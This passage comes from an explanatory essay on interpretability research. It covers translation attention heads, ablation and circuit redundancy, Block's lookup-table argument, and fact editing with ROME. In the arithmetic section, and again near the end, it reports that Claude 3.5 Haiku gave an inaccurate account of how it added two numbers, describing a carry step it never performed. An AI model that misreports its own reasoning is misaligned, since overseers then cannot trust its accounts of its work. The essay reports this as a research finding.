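where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities of token w after the clean and corrupted prompts. This precaution may not have mattered much, since patching at the first token picked out many of the same heads.

The study covered 11 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The 20 translation directions were from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof, and from each of these into English. In Gemma 3 12B, the model with the most detailed results, only five to ten heads stood out, which the researchers put at under 1% of the total. These heads were mostly the same in every direction.

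The heads for the two subtasks were largely different, though they overlapped more than chance would predict. The researchers took the top 5% of heads for each subtask and divided the number the two groups shared by the number of distinct heads across them, which gave 0.13. If each group had 100 heads, they would share 23, compared with about five if the groups were chosen at random.

### Switching the heads on and off

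To steer the model, Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's output over many clean prompts and added this average to the model's internal activations whenever it wrote a token. The prompt was now a single sentence, with no instructions or examples. When they steered with the top 1% of heads for each subtask, Gemma 3 12B had an average BLEU score of 34.9 translating from English. It scored 37.5 with five examples in the prompt and no steering, but that figure averages all 20 directions, so the gap is only approximate. On MetricX, an automatic measure of errors from 0 (best) to 25, the model scored 4.7 with steering and 4.1 with examples.

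Steering also matched or beat an explicit instruction to translate. In the smallest Gemma model, it worked much better than the instruction, which the model was too small to follow reliably.

Steering only one group of heads gave poor scores. The paper calls the two groups "language heads" and "translation heads", but "meaning heads" is a clearer name for the second. With only the meaning heads steered, the model often translated accurately into Chinese or Spanish instead of French. With only the language heads steered, it wrote French but sometimes produced just the word "Vrai" ("True"). The division isn't clean, though, because three of the five outputs the paper prints from steering only the language heads are full French translations. Perhaps when the model is pushed to write French after an English sentence, a translation is often the most likely continuation.

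The researchers gave the model an instruction to translate and ablated the chosen heads by setting their outputs to zero. Removing as few as 1% of the heads made the translations much worse, while removing random heads did not have the same effect. Without its language heads, the model drifted out of French, as in "un homme appelé Aristarchus said that the Solar System moved around the Sun". When the meaning heads were removed instead, it stayed in French but lost content, reducing two sentences about how the scientific method guides research to the statement that science aims to understand the world around us.

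Psychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one part mainly impairs one ability and damage to another part mainly impairs another. It is better evidence than either result alone, because if only the choice of language had suffered, that ability might just be more fragile and fail first after any damage.

The results also depended on the direction of translation. When Gemma translated from English, its performance collapsed without language heads and declined gradually as meaning heads were removed. When it translated into English, the meaning heads mattered more, and the model kept writing English whichever heads were missing. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that English is the default because it dominates the training text, and that the model needs language heads to override this default. If the invented interpreter used a model like this, it would depend on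 its language heads much less when translating French to English than English to French.

The vectors used for steering also fit the proposed division. Meaning vectors from one pair of languages worked about as well for another pair, with exceptions such as Wolof, which the model writes badly. The researchers converted some vectors into the tokens they promote most strongly. In a smaller Gemma model, the French language vector promoted "French", "Quebec" and "France", and the Swahili one promoted "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The meaning vectors promoted a jumble of tokens from many languages.

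### Translating single words

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already used single words to look for the parts of translation in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*. A clean prompt gave a word such as "cloud" and then the name of the target language, and the model had to continue with the translation. The corrupted prompt replaced the language's name with a word such as "Nothing". They used only words that the model translated correctly.

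The researchers used *path patching*, which puts a corrupted value into one component during a clean run and holds the other heads at their clean values. This separates the component's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads. They counted a head as crucial if patching it changed the correct word's score by more than 1%.

Under 5% of the attention heads in Llama 2 7B were crucial, and most of these were in layers 12 to 20 or the last two layers. Language pairs with the same source or target language shared over 60% of their crucial heads. Accuracy on English-to-Chinese words fell sharply as the researchers disabled more of the crucial heads, but changed by no more than 2% when they disabled random heads instead.

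The researchers grouped the crucial heads into three roles, based on which tokens each head drew information from. *Source heads* draw on the word to be translated. *Indicator heads* draw on tokens that indicate the task, such as language names and the colon before the answer. *Positional heads* draw mainly on neighbouring tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), the components that rework the numbers at each position separately. As the model translated the German or Russian word for "book" into Chinese, they compared what each MLP added with the model's vectors for "book" in several languages. In layers 16 to 26, the English vector was the closest match. The similarity to English then declined before the model output the Chinese word. The researchers compare this to a person translating between two foreign languages by way of their native one.

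Similarity is weaker evidence than an intervention. The middle layers might represent the concept of a book in a form that belongs to no language but is closest to the English word because the model learned mostly from English. To test whether the English-like stage affects the Chinese output, researchers could alter that stage and see whether the output changes to match.

The researchers then trained only the crucial heads on human translations, to see whether this would improve the model as much as training everything. They found that 64 heads gave the best balance between quality and cost. For Llama 2 7B, the results were:

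| What the training changed | Chinese to English (BLEU) | German to English (BLEU) | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.6 | 24.8 | 45.9% |
| All parameters | 20.4 | 35.4 | 42.6% |
| Crucial heads | 21.3 | 37.1 | 46.0% |
| Random components | 16.9 | 32.5 | 45.9% |

Training the crucial heads worked at least as well as training the whole model, and it didn't reduce general knowledge. This is useful to engineers, but it is weaker evidence about where translation happens. For German, training random components gained 7.7 points, compared with 12.3 for the crucial heads, so most of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right heads. For Chinese, the gains were 1.3 and 5.7 points. Also, a head that improves translation after training may have contributed little to it before.

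Further training can change which heads are crucial. The set of crucial heads changed considerably after the researchers trained Llama 2 on another billion tokens of ordinary text, but hardly changed after they trained it on translation examples. A list of a model's crucial heads may therefore not apply to the next version.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that few heads matter and that many of the same ones matter across languages. Lasnier and colleagues also applied their method to Llama 2 7B for English to Chinese, which allows a direct comparison. Four of the five heads that Zhang and colleagues ranked highest were language heads, which makes sense because replacing a language's name with "Nothing" mainly removes information about which language to write. The head that Zhang and colleagues ranked eighth was the third most important meaning head.

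But head 8 in layer 31, which Zhang and colleagues had ranked first, had almost no effect in the later study. This may be because Lasnier and colleagues patched in averages over many prompts. If the head passes on information about the particular word, such as "cloud", averaging over different texts would erase its contribution. Their method also missed heads that another group had found to link each translated word to its source. Lasnier and colleagues attribute that mismatch to the two methods' different aims.

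### Starting a translation and producing one

Averaging also limits what the steering experiment can show. The researchers added the same averaged vectors for every sentence, so the vectors can't have contained the meaning of any particular sentence or the French words for it. They could push the model towards translating, but other components had to process the English and find the French. The top 1% of heads are therefore sufficient to start translation in an otherwise intact model, but not to translate on their own.

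Lasnier and colleagues patched only attention heads, so they couldn't measure what MLPs contribute. In the single-word study, where a 1% change in the correct word's score was enough for a head to count as crucial, patching the MLP in the last layer changed that score by about 70%.

The two subtasks also divide translation unevenly. Cummins wanted the simpler capacities in a functional analysis to be much less sophisticated than the capacity they explain. Choosing a language is much less sophisticated than translating, but producing a sentence with the same meaning is most of what a translator does, so that subtask still needs its own analysis.

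### Subtasks chosen in advance

Lasnier and colleagues chose their subtasks before looking inside any model, and their prompts could reveal only heads that respond to those two differences. Prompts that contrasted formal with casual French would also produce a ranking of heads, but this wouldn't prove that choosing a level of formality is a basic part of translation.

Researchers could judge how much the overlap of 0.13 means by calculating the same figure for contrasts that nobody regards as separate subtasks, such as two ways of scrambling the meaning. If those groups of heads overlapped just as little, the small overlap would come from the method. The ablations are some evidence against this, because removing the language heads mostly damaged meaning less than language.

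Comparisons with random components can also mislead, because a model can need a component that doesn't carry the answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons (individual units inside MLPs) in a small model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But the 12 neurons didn't seem to contain anything about the particular city. They had nearly the same values for every question, so replacing those values with values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect.

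The translation ablations also set heads to zero and used random heads as the control. A better control would give the language heads the values they have when the model writes Spanish. If these heads carry the choice of language, a French translation should become a Spanish one with the same meaning. The steering experiments come close to this, because they produced translations into the language the language vectors came from, even when the meaning vectors came from a different language pair.

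### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also miss components that matter. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another can compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect compensation for many individual attention heads.

The best-known case is in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally supply the name, and eight others act as backups. Disabling heads one at a time is a poor way to find the backups, because the main three are still working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares each remaining head before and after removing the main three. With this method, a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time,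 compared with 60% for disabling heads one at a time and 50% for guessing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components don't switch on when another fails. They studied models that judge whether statements are true, and varied the strength λ of the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it is reversed. Within this range, the contribution of another component was close to a straight line:

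E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 when the signal is normal and +1 when it is absent. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although it seems to start compensating when the signal is removed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a *counterweight*. Of the 81 candidates they tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights.

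Counterweights make the main component's effect look smaller in an ablation than it is. If the main component adds 10 to the correct answer's score and its counterweight responds by subtracting 3, the net gain is 7. Removing the main component also removes the response, so the score falls by 7 rather than 10. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the Mary and John task were counterweights, so some heads thought to be dormant backups may have been active all along.

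The lists of important heads for translation may therefore be incomplete. This doesn't cast doubt on the heads that the two studies found, because removing them caused large losses despite any compensation.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that reproduces some behaviour of a network. Finding one that works perfectly doesn't show that it is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, which was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that did the task perfectly. Each could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 different ways, on average.

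This is a problem for functional analysis itself, as well as for the search for parts. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these break the capacity into different parts. Two candidate procedures for XOR both matched the network perfectly when tested by intervention.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for circuits that do the Mary and John task, penalising overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits they found had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each did the task perfectly when the researchers removed everything else.

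Chen and colleagues say that this differs from a backup taking over, and their figures support them. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but the network then gets only 46% of cases right, when guessing would get 50%. The second circuit works alone but doesn't keep the network working when the first is removed, so it is hard to know which of them the intact network relies on, if either. A search through tens of thousands of connections might put together a circuit that the network hardly uses.

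Some differences between circuits may not matter. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that required copying a word from earlier in the text. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found with one kind of word generally worked for the other. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy a token under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. The tests distinguished the two.

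If several circuits carry out the same steps, as in the copying task, a functional analysis can be right even though no single set of parts corresponds to it. The analysis is in doubt if they carry out different steps, as in the interpretations of the XOR network. Chen and colleagues compare connections and accuracy, which doesn't show whether their circuits carry out the same steps. They conclude that a circuit is one valid way to realise a behaviour, and that researchers shouldn't present it as the only mechanism.

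Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. Researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and ask whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. The language heads do well by this standard, since an engineer can use them to change the language of the output. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several tests, or to account for the parts it leaves out. The problem may also be less severe outside toy networks. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But larger networks had more, so it's unclear how many to expect in a language model that is both large and versatile.

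### Evidence for one decomposition

The meaning heads might help a model preserve meaning, or they might only detect that the examples are translations. The corrupted prompts can't distinguish these possibilities, because pairing English sentences with unrelated French ones removes both the shared meaning and any sign that the task is translation. Researchers could instead pair English sentences with English paraphrases, where the two analyses predict different results. The heads probably help preserve meaning if they also matter for paraphrasing, and probably detect the translation task if they matter only when the languages differ.

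A decomposition would also gain support if it predicted failures that nobody had yet observed, and if the predictions held for several models and for new kinds of text. Researchers should disable heads in combination as well as one at a time, because other heads may compensate when one is disabled. They should also replace the heads' values with those from closely related prompts as well as with zeros.

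Both translation studies used text models that received the whole source word or sentence before translating it, so neither provides evidence about how the invented interpreter recognises speech or decides when to speak. A tester could study its timing by comparing recordings that stop just before and just after "rouge" in "une voiture rouge". Patching could identify heads that respond when the colour word arrives. If disabling those heads made the interpreter say "a car" too early but left its translations of complete recordings unchanged, that would be evidence of a separate subsystem for timing.

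## Separating stored information from the processes that use it

Disabling attention heads can show which components a model needs to translate, but a translator also has to retain the fact that "rouge" means "red". *Stored information* is the information a system retains and uses, such as word meanings, facts or tables of answers. Two systems with the same competence can differ greatly in how much they store and how much they compute.

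### Storing answers or working them out

There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a table with the sum of every ordered pair needs 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries. A program with this table can add two-digit numbers without doing any arithmetic. The same kind of table for three-digit numbers needs 810,000 entries, and each further digit multiplies the size by 100. The column method taught at school needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length, but it takes more steps than looking up a sum in a table.

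There are also methods in between, which handle several columns at a time. To add two twelve-digit numbers, a program could use any of these tables, along with the rule for carrying:

| Digits handled at once | Entries in the table | Look-ups per sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 4 |
| 12 | 10^24 | 1 |

A few extra steps save an enormous amount of storage, and the saving is even larger for language. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 20,000^10, or about 10^43, strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but even if only one in 10^24 made sense, there would be 10^19 sentences to translate. A model with a trillion parameters that somehow kept one translation in each parameter would hold only one in ten million of those translations. A program can memorise the answers to a particular test, but if it reliably translates new ten-word sentences, it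 must build most of its translations from smaller pieces.

### Block's conversing machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations using only a lookup table. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anybody says. This view comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

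Block's programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which the machine's side makes sense. The list is finite because people can type only finitely many strings of letters in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds every conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

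The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types within the hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that a capacity for sensible responses isn't enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He calls this doctrine *psychologism*. Block would still count Martians as intelligent if they processed information differently from people, as long as they didn't work like this machine.

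He supports the argument with the example of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

Block's machine has the competence to converse for an hour, but that competence has no interesting functional analysis. The simpler capacities behind it are comparing sentences, picking a conversation and printing a line, and their organisation is simple too. Almost everything impressive about the conversation comes from the machine's stored list of conversations.

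### Size, time and the origin of the table

Block estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure he calls arbitrary. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. The programmers could shorten the list by choosing a single reply to each thing the judge might type. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then vary, but that still leaves about 10^750 conversations.

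Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour, but it doesn't undermine the use of behaviour as evidence. Anyone who meets a real machine that converses well for an hour on unexpected subjects can be sure it isn't using Block's list.

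Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block thinks this concedes his point because it sets a condition on internal processing. He adds that the condition is ambiguous. It might admit some version of his machine if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and it might exclude people if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

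Another objection is that the machine runs out of replies after an hour, while a person could continue. Block points out that people die, so they couldn't pass a test that lasted 500 years either. One could reply, in the spirit of Chomsky, that people would have an unlimited capacity if we set aside death, boredom and limited memory. Block accepts that this may be true of people and false of his machine. But stating the difference requires distinguishing the mechanisms that process language from memory and motivation, which a behaviourist can't do. This isn't a problem for someone explaining an AI system, since a functional analysis should distinguish a list that ends from a method that would continue with more memory.

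Block's machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, whoever wrote the replies in its table. He says in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if the table had come about by a cosmic accident. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Critics could object that crediting the programmer implies that no machine has any intelligence of its own, because people design them all. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would apply those methods itself. Language models learn from text that people wrote, but the text's human origin doesn't settle whether a model merely repeats it.

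*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If so, behaviour could still settle whether a system is intelligent. But it is hard to find a fault in the machine's behaviour that its programmers couldn't remove by writing a better list.

### A small table inside a larger method

Real models combine stored answers with methods for working things out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke its internal activations down into *features*, patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 9. They traced which features influenced which others.

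Two paths ran in parallel. One led from features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. The other led from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they pick out 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The second path works like a table of single-digit sums, which the model has memorised much as people do. The first path only needs to be roughly right, because any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. If the model always combined the paths in this way, a bad estimate would make its answer wrong by a multiple of ten.

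When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But they found that it had used the same features as before, none of which carries a digit. According to the researchers, a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic separately. A tester therefore can't rely on a model's own account of what it has stored and what it works out.

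The feature that acts as the table entry for 6 and 9 is also used in tasks that don't look like sums. It was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The rest of the method seems to have worked as before, but with a different table entry.

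A stored sum can also be one step in a longer calculation. When the model worked out (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering "9", but they also fed into later steps that led to 27. The tracing method captures only part of what happens in the model, so it may have missed other paths.

### Locating and editing a fact

Many facts change, and engineers would like to correct a model's facts without retraining it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

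Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown" usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". The researchers then restored one internal state at a time to its original value and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The MLPs contributed much more than attention did at that token.

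Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers work as a memory. The activations for the subject act as a *key* k, and multiplying the key by a matrix of parameters W gives a *value* v that encodes facts about the subject:

Wk = v

Attention in later layers copies the information to the end of the sentence. To edit a fact, ROME changes W so that the same key gives a new value, while altering the values for other keys as little as possible.

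A toy memory with two parameters shows why it is hard to change one stored output without disturbing others. Its output is 10x + 5y, where the pair (x, y) is the key. The keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both give 10. To make the first key give 20, we can change the 10 to 20, but then the second key gives 16. Changing the 5 to −2.5 brings the second key back to 10. These two requirements fix both parameters, so a third key, (0, 1), now gives −2.5 instead of 5.

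ROME did well on 7,500 invented facts. After each edit, GPT-2 XL always or almost always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer also installed the false answers, but the model then preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time. When Meng and colleagues used ROME to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

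The edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so an engineer has to change both. A person who learned the first would normally know the second.

### Location and editing success

If a fact is stored in a particular layer, that layer should be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, it compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME changed the fact when applied to that layer.

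At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits tended to work slightly worse when tracing gave a stronger signal (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Some layers are better for editing than others, but the better layers are much the same for every fact.

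Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing pointed to the same layers, but they compared averages over many facts. Both methods can point to the middle layers on average even if they point to different layers for individual facts.

ROME worked well at every layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last, even when tracing suggested that the fact was elsewhere. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where location might matter more, but tracing still predicted little about how well the edits worked. They conclude that tracing shows where information passes through a model, but not where an engineer can best change it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the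 original fact in that layer.

### What edits fail to change

Most researchers still think facts are stored mainly in the MLPs. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) assumes this, while *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) more cautiously describes the storage as "distributed but partially localizable". *STEAM* (2025) asks the harder question of whether an edited fact becomes part of what a model knows or is only hard-coded into its output.

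Editing a model's stored information about someone's birthplace should change its answer however the question is worded, as well as its answers to questions that depend on the birthplace, such as which country the person was born in. It should not change answers about the person's employer. According to *ALOE* (2026), current editing methods disturb other facts about the same person and fail to update the facts that an edit implies. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which edits succeeded less often when the questions were natural, the model answered freely or the engineers made many edits in a row. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that edited facts can also revert to the old ones.

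Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared many methods and found that most collapse as edits accumulate. After 100 edits with the ROME method, a model trained to reason step by step solved almost none of the mathematics problems in their tests. In some other cases, the edited model produced the new fact as its next token but then returned to the old one in its written reasoning.

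Ren and colleagues suggest that small changes do so much harm because a model's activations vary much less in some directions than in others. An edit that shifts the activations by 0.01 hardly matters in a direction where their typical size is 10, but it is ten times as large as the normal signal where their typical size is 0.001. Larger relative shifts went with worse results for ROME, but not reliably for AlphaEdit, a newer method. Ren and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

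### Information kept outside the model

Engineers can also leave the parameters alone and put new facts in a searchable store. When a question arrives, software finds the relevant entries and adds them to the prompt. Ren and colleagues tested a simple method of this kind, called SCR, against methods that edit parameters. These are the percentages of correct answers from the reasoning model after a long series of edits:

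| Method | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Questions that depend on the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 |
| SCR (external store) | 90 | 90 | 45 |

The store did best in every column, but the model still got more than half of the dependent questions wrong, because working out what follows from a fact is harder than finding it.

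Keeping information in a model's parameters rather than in a store is another way to trade more preparation for less work later. Editing parameters takes longer than adding an entry to a store, but the edited model answers as quickly as before. With a store, every question requires a search and a longer prompt, and for the invented interpreter, the extra time counts towards the three-second limit.

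A hospital might still prefer an interpreter that keeps drug names in a glossary, because staff can read, correct or delete an entry and know that the rest of the glossary is unchanged. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* observes that such stores make information easier to trace, but that the right entry becomes harder to find as entries accumulate.

A program that uses a glossary still has to interpret the entries. If an entry gives "avocat" as "lawyer" or "avocado", the program has to choose between them, which requires a good deal of French. Adding instructions for choosing wouldn't remove this need, because the program would have to be able to apply the instructions, as in Ryle's regress. An external store therefore separates out only the information that engineers put there, and the rest stays in the parameters.

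### Knowledge as a limit on work

People say that someone knows the answer to 6 + 9, but not usually that they know the answer to 7,316 × 4,889, even if they could work it out on paper. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, builds a definition of knowledge on this difference. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed in October that a system knows how to reach a given level of performance on a task if

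w(λ) ≤ b

Here b is a budget of work, such as a number of computing steps. The *input bound* λ is the maximum length of any extra help the system receives, and w(λ) is the least work the system needs to reach that level with the best help within that bound. Whether a system knows something therefore depends on the budget.

Sunehag illustrates this with a search for a binary string. Suppose that a program has to find a ten-digit code, that the code is 1111111111, and that the program tests the possibilities in numerical order. With no help, it needs 2^10 = 1,024 tests. Each leading digit that somebody gives it halves the search, so

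w(λ) = 2^(10 − λ)

With two digits of help it needs 256 tests, and with three it needs 128, so on a budget of 200 tests it can find the code with three digits but not with two. With all ten digits it needs only one test, because the help then contains the answer, so the definition has to limit the help as well as the work.

Sunehag uses the term *work-reducing information* for anything a system retains that reduces the work. A table of chess endgames is an example, since a program that has one can look up the result of a position instead of searching for it. The saving is the difference between the least work needed without the table and the least needed with it, all else being equal.

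A method can save work in the same way. One example is a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, then becomes 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Simulating eight steps to find one cell's value takes 36 updates. But after two steps, a cell depends only on the starting values of itself and the cell two places to the right, because the cell between them enters the sum twice and cancels out. By repeating this argument, we find that after eight steps only the starting values of the cell itself and the one eight places to the right matter. A program that stores this rule can replace the 36 updates with a single addition, and the rule works for any number of steps that is a power of two.

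Sunehag's definition therefore measures how much stored information helps, but it does not distinguish stored answers from a stored method. Sunehag notes that a component may contain either or both, and that a large table of answers can help with more tasks than a narrow method can.

Block's machine is a good test of the definition. If the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree, with the judge's possible sentences in alphabetical order at each point, the machine can find one of 10^15 sentences in about 50 comparisons. By Sunehag's inequality, it counts as competent to converse for an hour using little computation. The enormous amount of work needed to write the replies doesn't affect this result, because Sunehag measures the work of acquiring a capability separately. This seems right for competence, since a buyer cares what a system can do now. But Sunehag also presents efficiency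 across a broad range of tasks as one view of intelligence, and on that view a table covering enough tasks would seem to count as intelligent, which Block would reject.

The inequality is also easier to confirm than to refute, because one successful run within the budget shows that a system knows how to do a task, while a tester has to rule out every permitted form of help to show that it doesn't. Nor can a tester tell from the amount of work alone whether a language model recalls an answer or calculates it, since the model does nearly the same amount of work for every token.

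### Drawing the line inside a network

In ordinary software, a programmer can keep a table of drug names in one file and the code that searches it in another. The code is stored too, so the table counts as information because of its role: the code looks things up in it. Whether something plays this role also depends on how finely we analyse the system. In column addition, the sum of 6 and 9 is a stored fact, but a machine could instead produce it through a process, by counting up nine from six.

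In Meng and colleagues' account, the matrix W holds the associations, and the model retrieves them by multiplying a key by W. The network's parameters therefore don't divide into data and programs as files do. As in the toy memory, each parameter contributes to many associations. ROME's damage to mathematical reasoning is consistent with this account, but it doesn't prove that facts and methods are inseparable, since AlphaEdit left the same model's reasoning almost intact after 100 edits.

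Researchers also know less about skills than about facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that work on editing concentrates on facts because each has a clear subject, relation and answer. Researchers don't yet know whether other kinds of learning are stored in similar places. The heads that start translation, for example, seem to hold something closer to an instruction than a fact.

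Asking how replaceable a piece of information is may be more useful than asking where the line runs between information and process. Something behaves like stored information to the extent that an engineer can change it and the system then uses the new version wherever it would have used the old one, with its methods otherwise unchanged. A glossary entry comes close to meeting this standard. The table entry for 6 and 9 met it in the one citation where the researchers swapped it. Most edited facts don't, because the system still gives the old answers or wrong ones to questions that depend on them.

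Engineers could test how the invented interpreter handles French numbers by finding the activations that represent the value of "vingt" and changing them from 20 to 30. If the program combines stored values by a rule, "vingt-quatre" should become 34 and "quatre-vingt-dix-sept" should become 4 × 30 + 10 + 7, or 137. If it has a separate entry for each number, only "vingt" should change. If "vingt-quatre" changes but "quatre-vingt-dix-sept" stays at 97, the program probably calculates some numbers and stores others.

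## Judging whether a competent system understands

Suppose engineers trace every step the invented interpreter takes to turn "quatre-vingt-dix-sept" into "ninety-seven". People could accept the engineers' account and still disagree about whether the program understands French. Some think understanding a language is just translating it reliably, while others think it also requires the right internal organisation, or a conscious mind.

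Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, explain why people ask about understanding even when what they need is competence. Passengers can't check how a pilot would handle every emergency, and at best they know a little of the pilot's record, mostly from routine flights. Signs of understanding, such as a good explanation of why a wing stalls, are quicker to check, and they suggest the pilot will also cope with unfamiliar conditions. Queloz and Beckmann propose that people developed the concept of understanding as a proxy for this robust kind of competence.

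The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that understanding is the same thing as practical mastery. Queloz and Beckmann reply that understanding differs from competence, which is a matter of what someone succeeds in doing. In their view, understanding a subject is a matter of how someone's mind is organised, and requires a mental model of how the subject's parts are related, which makes it possible to predict new cases.

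The usual signs of understanding are less reliable in machines. People tend to understand things through short principles, partly because they have to show others what they know and teach it. A system trained only to predict has to do neither, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to read. Such a system may have a good model of its subject even if it can't state a neat principle. A neat explanation can also mislead. When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1, which it had not done.

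### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett argued that most competence in nature involves no understanding. In *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett (2018) gives the example of a bacterium, whose parts are structured as they are for good engineering reasons. The bacterium benefits from these reasons without understanding them. Dennett calls them "free-floating rationales" because no mind represents them until a biologist works them out. Similarly, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and gets all the food, with no idea why this helps. People also often benefit from their behavior without understanding why. For example, we find certain things disgusting, typically for good reasons that scientists have only recently discovered.

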